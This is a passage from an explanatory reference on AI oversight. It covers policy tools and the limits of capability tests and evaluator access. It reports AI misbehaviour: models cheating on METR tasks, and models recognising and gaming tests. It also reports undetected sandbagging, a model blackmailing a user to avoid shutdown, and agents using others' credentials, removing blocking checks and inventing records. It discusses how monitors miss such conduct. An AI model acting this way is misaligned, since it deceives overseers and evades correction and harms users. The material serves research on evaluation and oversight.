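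A harder objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers who spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach might then be inadequate, though they think it would still be needed for the largest companies, and they admit they have no very good answer for the rest. The Californian legislature made a similar concession in SB 53, writing that models from smaller companies may one day need further legislation. It's hard to see how anyone could tell when that legislation was needed without testing the smaller companies' models.

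The duties of covered companies would also involve assessing capabilities. In one version of the proposal, a company would regularly report whether it had discovered major new capabilities or dangerous propensities in any of its systems, and which tests it had used. This avoids having to define what counts as a new model, but the reports would be of little use if the company's tests were poor.

### Liability and insurance

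Liability law doesn't need a list of dangerous models either, because it applies after harm occurs. Someone who suffers a loss sues and has to convince a court that the developer caused it, usually through a lack of reasonable care. SB 1047 would have written that duty of care into statute for the largest models and let the state's attorney general seek damages when a breach led to mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

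A court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care would still have to consider capabilities, because the answer depends largely on what the developer knew, or should have found out, about what its model could do. A developer that ran no tests might plead ignorance, and the court would then have to work out what a competent test would have shown. One measure that Casper and colleagues recommend would help by letting courts compare a defendant's safety documents with those of similar developers.

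Liability can discourage the testing it relies on. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about engineers who email their safety concerns, because opposing lawyers can use the emails in court. They cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, which Ford lost after discussing the risk of the Pinto's fuel tank in internal documents. Unless developers have a separate duty to document dangers, their lawyers may prefer that nobody write them down.

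A standard that developers can meet in advance would make the duty of care more predictable. *Liability for Misuse of Models* describes a proposal by Dean Ball, co-author of the Carnegie paper, on who should be liable when customers misuse a model. Under his proposal, government-licensed private bodies would write the standards and compete with one another. They too would need to know what models could do to decide which precautions were reasonable.

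Insurers need the information sooner, because they have to set a price before anything goes wrong. Suppose an insurer offers $1 billion of cover for a catastrophe. If the chance of a claim is 0.1% a year, the premium has to be at least $1 million, and if the chance is 1%, it has to be at least $10 million. An insurer who thinks half of developers carry the lower risk and half the higher, but can't tell them apart, has to charge everyone $5.5 million. The safer developers would be paying more than five times their expected losses, so some would go without insurance. The riskier ones would stay, and the premium would rise towards $10 million.

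Car insurers price risk from records of past accidents and seldom need to examine anyone's driving. No such record exists for AI catastrophes. Until one does, an insurer has to estimate the danger from capabilities and safeguards, charge enough to cover the worst case, or exclude catastrophes from the policy.

### Incidents and monitoring after release

Overseers can also manage without tests by monitoring incidents. California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty for breaking the law is $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. An overseer receiving such a report needs to know what happened and which model was involved, but doesn't need a prior estimate of the model's capabilities.

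Monitoring can also reveal things that tests can't, such as whether a system works as expected in real use and what unexpected effects it has. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It points out that most testing before release happens in controlled settings, that a model may respond differently to the same input on different occasions, and that some models can detect that they are being evaluated.

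The same report gives many reasons why this doesn't yet work well. There is no agreed standard for what to monitor. Each incident database uses its own criteria, and one workshop participant complained that incident monitoring depended heavily on what the news covered. People who see a model behave strangely don't know whether to report it to the same place as an ordinary security flaw. Developers often don't know how customers use their models, and the logs they could learn this from may contain private information that customers can't legally share.

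Incident reports also come too late for the worst risks, because if the first serious incident is a catastrophe, a good reporting system can only help prevent later ones. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that these successes made people less attentive to warnings.

Near misses could give earlier warning. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues proposed that developers report harms that almost happened, along with evidence of dangerous capabilities, to governments, independent experts and other developers that share such information themselves. They noted that the AI Incident Database, which had more than 2,000 reports, covered only tangible harm.

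California's definition is narrow in the same way. According to a later California Assembly analysis, amendments limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm. Three of the four categories in the final law require injury, death or the harm from a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must make catastrophe materially more likely and occur outside a test designed to provoke it. An agent that acts against outside organisations without being asked, as some did in AISI's tests in July 2026, would probably not be covered by any of the four categories if it injured nobody, did modest damage and didn't deceive its developer.

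Recognising a near miss takes some knowledge of capabilities, because the overseer has to judge how much worse the event could have been. A clumsy attempt to break into a server is more serious if the model was one step away from succeeding than if it can do no better. Rao and colleagues also include measuring a system's capabilities in their definition of monitoring, so some monitoring is capability assessment that continues after release.

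### Duties to disclose, and the dispute about evidence

Legislators can also require developers to keep records and disclose them. A wider dispute over "evidence-based" AI policy concerns whether legislators should do this before the risks are well established.

Some people think governments should know more before they act. Casper and colleagues, who disagree, quote several of them. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote in 2024 that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, they should have strong evidence of the risks it addresses. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress urged the governor to reject SB 1047, partly because they feared unintended consequences for American competitiveness. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted to keep to existing regulation until people understood what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems. Arvind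 Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that nobody can meaningfully estimate the risk from future human-level AI, because there are no past cases to check the estimate against.

Casper and colleagues reply that the missing evidence won't appear by itself, because AI companies hold much of it. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so other researchers couldn't learn from it. Casper and colleagues also point to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which delayed regulation for years by calling for more research.

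Casper and colleagues base their argument on a distinction between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on a food ingredient limits what manufacturers may sell. Process rules limit how developers go about their work, as a requirement to print nutrition facts does. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the evidence. The paper lists 15 process measures, including registration of models, internal and independent risk assessments, records of computing use, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reports. By its count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them, while Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government AI institute.

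Bommasani and colleagues asked for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policy, and also called for a registry, evaluations and incident reporting. Casper and colleagues object that this proposal gave regulators no particular role in those measures. Casado's standard is much stricter and would seem to rule out even a registration duty until the risks were understood. The argument about missing evidence therefore works well against Casado but less well against Bommasani and colleagues.

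Defenders of a high standard can still object that process rules are sometimes burdensome. Casper and colleagues answer that leading developers have already promised to take the most burdensome steps on the list. That is a fair point about the largest companies, but a weaker one about smaller companies that have made no such promise. Another worry is that disclosure will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy shouldn't be protected from information. This seems right, although policymakers can misread what they receive, especially if a developer that tests thoroughly appears more dangerous than one that hardly tests.

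California's experience suggests that the two positions are compatible. SB 1047, which threatened developers with damages, failed. A year later the state enacted SB 53, which mostly requires developers to publish and report information, and whose preamble refers to building a "robust and transparent evidence environment". In between, a working group set up to advise the state published a report co-written by Bommasani. The Assembly committee drew on that report when it added capability thresholds to what developers had to disclose. SB 53 therefore applies without a capability test but requires information about capabilities, partly on the advice of people who wanted more evidence.

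Disclosure alone doesn't make anyone safe. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group ARI (2026) counts three American states with laws that require safety frameworks from frontier developers, but complains that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. An official can check whether a company has published a framework without knowing anything about the model. To judge whether its safeguards are adequate, the official has to know what they guard against. Illinois goes further than publication by requiring outside audits.

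### Bans and pauses

A ban requires the least knowledge to start. Ordinarily, a regulator who wants to stop a model has to show that it is dangerous. A legislature could instead forbid every training run above a certain size, or every release, until the developer shows that the model is safe. If nobody knows what the model can do, it stays off the market. Whether that is worth the lost benefits depends on calculations like those in the earlier worked example.

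The overseer still has to know whether developers are obeying. Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution at Stanford, argues that a verification problem makes enforcing limits on frontier AI development fundamentally different from enforcing earlier controls on technologies with both civilian and military uses. The problem is finding out who is training what, and capability tests won't solve it because an inspector can't test a model that a developer has hidden.

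Lifting the ban would again require assessing capabilities. A developer could try to show that its model lacks the dangerous ability, which is much harder than showing that an ability is present. Or it could try to show that its safeguards would hold even if the model had the ability. That also takes testing, because a safeguard that stops a weak model may not stop a strong one. Whoever bears the burden of proof has to produce the evidence and loses if there isn't any, but the evidence still has to address what the model can do.

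A pause with a fixed end date avoids this difficulty because it ends without anyone having to prove anything. But the end of the pause isn't evidence of safety. Unless people have used the time to build safeguards or better tests, they face the same decision as before.

Governments can also stop releases without announcing a standard. ARI reported in August 2026 that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". If that is accurate, officials can block a model without a public assessment of it. This isn't full oversight, though, because nobody outside the government can tell what criteria the officials are using, and a developer can't know what to fix.

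### Which rules can start without assessment?

Nearly all of these rules can start before anyone has tested the model in question. What differs is how soon they need the results of a test, and for what:

| Rule | Can it start without a capability test? | What needs knowledge of capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Yes | Lowering the line to keep up with a particular danger; hearing European appeals |
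| Company size or spending | Yes | Checking the company's reports; deciding when to cover smaller developers |
| Liability | Yes | Deciding what the developer should have foreseen |
| Insurance | Only at a worst-case price, or with exclusions | Setting the premium |
| Incident reporting | Yes | Judging how serious a near miss was |
| Documents and disclosure | Yes | Judging whether safeguards are adequate |
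| Ban or pause | Yes | Lifting it on grounds of safety |

Overseers can therefore act before they measure capabilities, but the case for needing those measurements is much stronger for later decisions. Registration, spending thresholds and disclosure mainly help an overseer learn about developers. An overseer who wants to use that information to approve one model and stop another will soon need to know what each can do. The clearest exception is a ban that nobody intends to lift. It can work for years without capability tests if the overseer can detect violations, but it also forbids every harmless and useful model in its scope.

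## What can a capability test show, and what can it not?

Overseers usually rely on tests to decide which models to approve and which to stop. The earlier worked example assumed the overseer knew that the test caught 80% of dangerous models. Nobody knows that figure for the tests AI developers use, so overseers have to use a test's design to judge how much its result means.

### Lower and upper bounds

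A model can fail at a task it is capable of doing if the testers give it poor tools, unclear instructions or too few attempts. Its failures are therefore weaker evidence about its capabilities than its successes. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude that tests can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds.

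One of their examples is CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of hacking skill. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the benchmark's buffer overflows, which are flaws that let a program write more data into a piece of memory than fits there. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools. With it, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt, and all of them when it could try repeatedly. The 5% result was therefore too low, by a factor of at least 14, as an estimate of the model's limit.

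The number of attempts matters too. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in every 200 attempts on average. A tester who tries 50 times has a 78% chance of seeing no successes (0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78), but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts should expect about five successes.

Even a success is limited evidence, because the model may have remembered the answer or found a shortcut instead of doing the task. A score of 60% on a set of security questions is also weak evidence of how well a model could break into real systems, because the problems attackers face don't come from that set. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a test can make a model look safer than it is, since the model may do better in the real world, where it can use approaches the testers never considered.

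A failure is still some evidence that a model lacks an ability. In the worked example, failing to show the dangerous ability cut the chance that a model was dangerous from 10% to 2.3%. But Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out everything a model can do, so nobody can say how much a failure should lower the estimate.

### What a reassuring result assumes

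Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), they list what has to be true before a failed test is good evidence that a model is safe:

- The testers have thought of every way in which the model could cause serious harm.
- The test tasks are valid proxies. Nobody can ask a model to carry out a real attack, so testers use an easier or safer substitute. A model that fails the substitute must also be unable to do the real thing.
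- The testers have elicited the model's full ability.

Proxies can fail in simple ways. Suppose testers use a model's ability to write an original exploit as a proxy for its ability to break into a company. A model that can't write one might still get in by persuading an employee to hand over a password.

The test catches a dangerous model only if all three assumptions hold. If each has an 80% chance of holding for a given dangerous model, and the chances are independent, the test catches 0.8³ ≈ 51% of dangerous models. This is too low for the overseer in the worked example, who should ignore the test and require strict safeguards for everyone if it catches less than 55%.

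Barnett and Thiergart think developers could in principle justify these assumptions for misuse. Testers would only have to be better than likely attackers at getting the model to do harmful work, and developers can help by giving them a version without safety training and letting them train it further. Testers lose this advantage if someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because the thief can also retrain the model. Even without a theft, testers may have no advantage over a hostile state with its own experts.

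A model that acts on its own is a harder case, because testers have to find everything the model could find, including methods of attack that no person has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart see no way at present to justify the assumption that testers can do this.

Developers need further assumptions to forecast from tests what the next model will do. They look for a precursor, an easier skill that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. For instance, a model can probably write simple programs before it can hide a back door in a complicated one. But the two skills may appear so close together that no test falls between them. Suppose a developer tests its models each time training compute grows fourfold, and the dangerous skill needs only twice as much compute as its precursor. There is then about an even chance that both skills appear between the same two tests.

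Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and to stop development if the justification is inadequate. Publication and review would take little effort, but the stopping rule might halt most frontier development, since Barnett and Thiergart argue that no one can currently justify several of the assumptions.

### When elicitation does limit the risk

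Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives a more hopeful answer. Redwood Research is a nonprofit that works on keeping control of AI systems that may be untrustworthy. Its post addresses how much harm a particular model could cause in a particular setting. That question is narrower than what a model could ever do at most, and it can sometimes be answered.

Testers choose a measure of harm, such as the number of back doors a model inserts into a company's code each month. They build a proxy task, elicit the best performance they can, and extrapolate from the result to the real setting. The extrapolation gives an upper bound on harm only if the testers replace every untrusted person or model with a substitute at least as dangerous.

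Whether a test shows what human attackers could do with a model depends mainly on how the testers' skill and labour compare with the attackers'. Redwood Research imagines a red team of 100 full-time contractors, which is probably larger and more skilled than all the lone terrorists who might try to use the model. If someone publishes a better elicitation method, the red team can read about it as easily as the terrorists can. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can also repeat the test as methods improve, and withdraw the model if the result changes.

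The red team can't match the entire research community. If someone later finds a better method than the red team's, a developer that has published the model's weights can't take them back. A test result that justifies offering a model as an online service may therefore not justify publishing its weights.

The risk from a model that deliberately does badly is harder to bound. The main remedy is to train the model on tasks similar to those in the test and reward success. Redwood Research thinks this will work if the model also underperforms during training and the training signal punishes it. The argument weakens when there are only a few dangerous tasks to train on. If a developer has ten and keeps five for the test, the model might hold back on only one of those five. Training also can't reward a good performance that human graders fail to recognise.

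To check whether training can recover a hidden ability, researchers can deliberately build a model that hides one and then train it. Success with several such models is encouraging, but a model that learned to hide an ability without anyone intending it might respond differently to the training.

Despite their different conclusions, Redwood Research and Barnett and Thiergart both think testers can bound misuse if they are better equipped than the attackers, and both worry about abilities that humans can't demonstrate or judge. They differ mainly on whether training can reveal what an uncooperative model can do. Redwood Research calls this a messy empirical question, while Barnett and Thiergart think the current approach to testing can't settle it. If Redwood Research is right, an overseer can sometimes get an upper bound, but only for one setting, one set of attackers and a limited time.

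### METR's time horizons

The nonprofit METR produces one of the best-known measurements of AI capability, the 50% time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the method. METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, and records how consistently it completes each one. It then calculates the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length means the time a person would need, and eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) stresses that it doesn't mean how long the model can keep running.

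The idea fits the formula for capability from the start of this reference, with the logarithm of human working time as the measure of difficulty:

P(success) = σ(a(ln H − ln t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, H is the model's time horizon, and a sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

This also shows why the method breaks down for very capable models. Suppose that the longest tasks take a person eight hours and that a model completes 80% of them. The point where success falls to 50% lies beyond the data, so testers have to extrapolate. Since σ(x) is 0.8 when x is ln 4, the horizon is

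H = 8 × 4^(1/a) hours

This gives a horizon of 32 hours if a is 1, but 128 hours if a is 0.5. If the model had completed 90% of the tasks instead of 80%, the horizon with a at 1 would more than double, to 72 hours.

In June 2026 METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with the same set-up. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

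| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The middle interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. It is so wide because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

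Counting cheating as failure is a cautious way to measure what a model has shown, but it can underestimate what the model can do. When a model takes a shortcut on a ten-hour task, the attempt doesn't show whether it could have done the work honestly. It does show that the model has some skill at finding flaws in a test and is willing to use them.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI progress. The judgment may well be sound, but it no longer comes from METR's own measurement.

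### From test scores to real effects

A model that answers difficult questions about biology does not necessarily make novices better at laboratory work. In one randomised trial, 153 novices attempted tasks in a biology laboratory, some with help from mid-2025 AI models and others without. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed the work, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

If the two groups were almost equal in size, these percentages correspond to four people in one group and five in the other. The trial is therefore good evidence against a huge effect but not against a moderate one. A rough calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from about nine percentage points worse with AI to about six points better, and a six-point gain would have nearly doubled the success rate.

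The result also concerns novices, and models that developers have since surpassed. It is mainly useful here as a warning about using written tests as a proxy for practical success. Written questions test what a model knows, but a novice also needs steady hands, practice and the ability to recognise when something has gone wrong. The gap is probably smaller in computer security, where a model can carry out the work itself. The Anthropic engineers who woke up to a working exploit, for example, didn't need any practice to get it.

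### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness can make test results misleading, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in use. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, researchers showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. Common giveaways included artificial web pages and the typical format of test questions. The models also labelled too many transcripts as tests.

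Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in a safety test and in comparable real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the details. The test measured whether agents respected warnings, and the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. In 57.0–83.7% of test runs, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated, compared with 4.6–23.5% of runs in real use. Yet all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage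 points.

The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to explain much of the gap. Models succeeded in 61.3% of the runs in which they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings. They succeeded in only 22.8% of the runs in which they thought they had to resist malicious instructions planted by an attacker, presumably because they took the genuine warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then ran an experiment to check this explanation. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but naming the right objective raised its performance substantially and naming the wrong one lowered it.

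The test cases roughly matched the real ones, and the study covered only six models, all from one developer. Even so, it gives good reason to doubt that evaluation awareness always makes models look safer than they are.

In another case, telling a model that it was being tested did change its behaviour. A forum post by peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes a programming task that tempted models to cheat. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after the author added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The author calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative. The result doesn't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's finding, because the added sentence also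 hinted at what the benchmark measured.

How often models write that they are being tested is only a lower bound on how often they notice, since a model may notice a test without mentioning it. Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

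The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed models in simulated work as research assistants at an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. AISI reports that when it ran real tasks through the simulation, models couldn't reliably tell the simulated versions from the original records. However, they could sometimes recognise the invented scenarios that mattered for safety. AISI found no deliberate sabotage by three Anthropic models, and calls this encouraging initial evidence with important limitations.

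Rare but serious behaviour is difficult to test for, even if no model recognises a test. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing nothing in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. After 300 clean runs, a tester can therefore be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. A model that performs a million tasks a day could still misbehave in about 10,000 of them.

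The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, say that most tests before release are unrepresentative, cover too little and are recognisable as tests. Simulating the model's future use should help with all three problems. But Infobae reports that OpenAI's more capable models detect small inconsistencies in the simulated responses of tools, so later models may recognise a simulation that earlier ones did not.

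### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is a more direct threat to capability tests because it would lead testers to record a weakness that the model doesn't have. A model might sandbag because a person has told it to or because it objects to the task. It might also do so to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces. Anthropic worries most about these last two motives.

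OpenAI has found some evidence that GPT-6 Astra can sandbag without being detected. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model sometimes underperformed in tests without the monitors noticing. OpenAI stresses that the evidence comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade the monitors. The finding therefore concerns what Astra can do when asked, and doesn't measure how often it sandbags in ordinary tests.

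Redwood Research suggests looking for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by checking whether a model's score falls below the trend set by earlier models, or whether it fails easy tasks while solving harder ones. If a model sandbags on only a few tasks, its scores will look odd, but if it sandbags on many, ordinary training to improve its performance will tend to remove the behavior. Odd scores are harder to spot for unusual skills, because nobody knows what score to expect.

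Developers also read a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, for signs that it intends to underperform. OpenAI says this has become harder with Astra, which has more control over what it writes. Redwood Research judged in its post that models at the time were not capable enough for carefully targeted sandbagging. That was a reasonable argument for trusting a low score then, but overseers can't keep relying on it as models improve.

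### The dispute over scheming tests

Some tests are designed to detect scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its developers don't want. In July 2025 AISI criticised the research behind many of these tests. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, its main complaints were that the studies often relied on anecdotes, lacked hypotheses and control conditions, and drew exaggerated conclusions. AISI compared them to 1970s studies in which researchers, excited by the idea of talking to apes, read too much into chimpanzees' use of sign language.

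The best-known target was an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave models access to a fictional user's emails, which revealed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Newspapers reported that AI resorts to blackmail, but few emphasised that the researchers had tried repeatedly to get this result. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, explained that they had removed the model's other options one at a time. If the model tried to email the chief executive, for instance, they added to the scenario that the chief executive was on a plane.

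Lynch and his colleagues' defence was that the model could always have accepted being replaced, so nobody forced it to blackmail anyone. They wanted to show what the risk might look like, and Evan Hubinger, a member of the team, said they had made clear that this was a stress test and not normal use. Others objected that the critique was too broad. AISI itself acknowledged that not all of its criticisms applied to every paper, and credited an earlier study led by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research with a strong control condition.

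The two sides are partly answering different questions. The blackmail study shows that the behaviour is possible, just as a working exploit shows that a hacking skill is present. José Orallo, who studies evaluation at Cambridge, wanted to know how likely such behaviour is, what makes it more likely, and what mechanism produces it. A staged scenario can't show how likely the behaviour is, because the researchers chose the scenario for being extreme.

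AISI's demand for controls is easier to meet and just as important. To find out whether a model blackmails people to avoid being shut down, researchers should also run the same scenario without the planned shutdown. If blackmail is just as common, something else is causing it, such as the model treating the emails as a story that needs a dramatic ending. Sören Mindermann, a co-author of the blackmail study, agreed that the field needs more rigorous experiments, but thought it will also keep needing quick exploratory ones because models change so fast.

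The same faults appear outside scheming research. Harry Mayne of Oxford and his colleagues reviewed 445 AI evaluations in many areas and found that papers often failed to define their concepts and claimed more than their evidence supported. An overseer should therefore examine the design of a capability test as carefully as that of a scheming test.

### What a capability result leaves open

Even an accurate capability test doesn't show what a model will do unasked, and models differ widely in this. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports results from the testing company Gray Swan on how often models exploited flaws in a test to get a high score without doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Skill doesn't explain the difference, because the weaker model cheated more.

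METR concentrated on capability when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol because it thinks limited ability is the main reason current models don't escape human control catastrophically. If a model isn't capable of great harm, an overseer doesn't need to measure its propensity for harm precisely. METR expects propensity to matter more as models improve.

METR was also somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly. It reasoned that if OpenAI could catch the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour, OpenAI would probably also catch something worse. A future model with a cleaner record might therefore be more worrying. Its developer may have trained the bad behaviour out of it, or the model may have learned to hide it, and the test results could look the same in either case.

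A model's safeguards are separate from its capabilities. Gray Swan also ran 15 kinds of attack in which disguised instructions try to take over a model. They succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A programming test would not reveal that difference. It also would not show how much damage a hijacked model could do, because that depends on what its owner has given it access to.

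Finally, results can depend on how people use a model. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic warned in a November 2026 paper that single-question tests miss what happens over a conversation. In the paper's example, a user presents a romance scam, step by step, as an attempt to help a widowed relative find a partner. Anthropic therefore fails a model if any reply in the conversation is inappropriate. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, a conversation with 20 replies has an 18% chance of containing at least one harmful reply.

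### What tests do well

Capability tests are most reliable when they show that a model has a skill. A model can deliberately fail a test, but it can't easily pass one without the skill being tested, so positive results hold up well even if the model sandbags or recognises that it is being evaluated. The main exceptions are cheating and memorised answers, which testers can often detect by reading the record of what the model did.

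Fixed tests are also useful for comparing models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes them as a way to measure known risks, alongside adversarial audits and monitoring during training and use. If a new version does much worse than the last one on the same tasks, the developer has good reason to investigate, even if neither score predicts how often the problem will occur in practice.

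The audits look for problems that no fixed test covers. OpenAI gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for failures in its models. Infobae reports that the agents found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records without telling the user.

Tests based on real failures can directly improve safety. After incidents involving a model that worked on tasks for long periods, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the failures into new tests. As the model improved on those tests, it also behaved more safely in actual use. This is some of the best evidence that a test can predict real behaviour, though it comes from the developer and concerns failures that had already happened.

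Despite their doubts, Barnett and Thiergart also want testing to continue. It helps researchers understand how abilities develop, provides early warning of which jobs AI may automate, and gives people who disagree about regulation some shared facts. A test that finds a dangerous ability can also mark the latest point at which someone must act. They think the right time may be earlier, because a model can be dangerous before any test shows it.

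## How much access do assessors need?

Suppose that a tester asks a model to break into a simulated network and the model fails. There are at least four possible reasons:

- The model lacks the skill.
- It has the skill, but its training makes it refuse.
- A classifier blocked its answer.
- It recognised the test and held back.

Only the first case would still be reassuring if someone stole the model. The tester can't tell these cases apart without the developer's help, because the developer decides how much of the model and the company an outsider can examine.

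### Access to the model

With black-box access, an assessor can send a model inputs and read its outputs, but can't see anything in between. Most outside testing has worked this way. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outsiders testing early versions of its models before release, starting with GPT-4. Some outside testers have had less than a week, and others more than 20 working days.

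Black-box access is enough to find out what a product will do for an ordinary customer. It is also a fair way to test safeguards against misuse, since most attackers have no greater access. But if a model refuses a task, the refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done it.

To find out what someone could do with a model if its safeguards failed, testers need a "helpful-only" version, which the developer hasn't trained to refuse, and they need it without classifiers. A forum post, *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, treats this as the minimum that developers should share with outside evaluators. Testers who remove safeguards also need good containment. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testers had reported incidents in which a model's activity went beyond the intended limits of a test.

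A helpful-only model might still hold back. Assessors can check for this by reading its chain of thought, which developers share with some assessors and not others. In AISI's study of sabotage, for example, Souly and colleagues had the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5. METR found that automated monitors caught 52% of misbehaviour on average without an agent's reasoning and 80% with it. Seeing the reasoning probably helps human assessors too.

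White-box access also lets assessors examine a model's activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer), alter them, or train the weights further. In a 2024 paper, Stephen Casper and co-authors made the first full case that rigorous audits require this access. Apollo Research, which worked on the paper, gives the main reason in its note *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Black-box tests can establish that a model behaves in a certain way, but white-box methods can help explain why.

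The explanation matters more when models recognise tests, and Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need white-box access for this reason. A tester could look for a pattern in the activations that appears when the model thinks it is being tested, suppress it, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. The result wouldn't be conclusive, because the pattern might represent something else, such as the model noticing that the text is badly written. White-box access also lets assessors try further training, Redwood Research's remedy for sandbagging.

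Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model won't be enough to assess the risk of scheming, and proposes "training-run assessments". Assessors would examine checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), the tasks the model trained on, the behaviour that earned rewards, and what the developer did about warning signs. An earlier checkpoint may show bad behaviour that the finished model hides.

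### The case for working inside the company

An assessor who knows everything about a model may still not know how its developer uses it. AI companies use agents internally to write code, run experiments and help train other models, often with fewer restrictions than customers face. The danger depends on which systems the agents can reach, who monitors them, and how quickly anyone responds to an alarm.

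Companies can describe these arrangements to outsiders. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating developers shared their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. This information covers much more than a test of a model alone. But an assessor who receives a description of a monitoring system has to trust that the system works as described.

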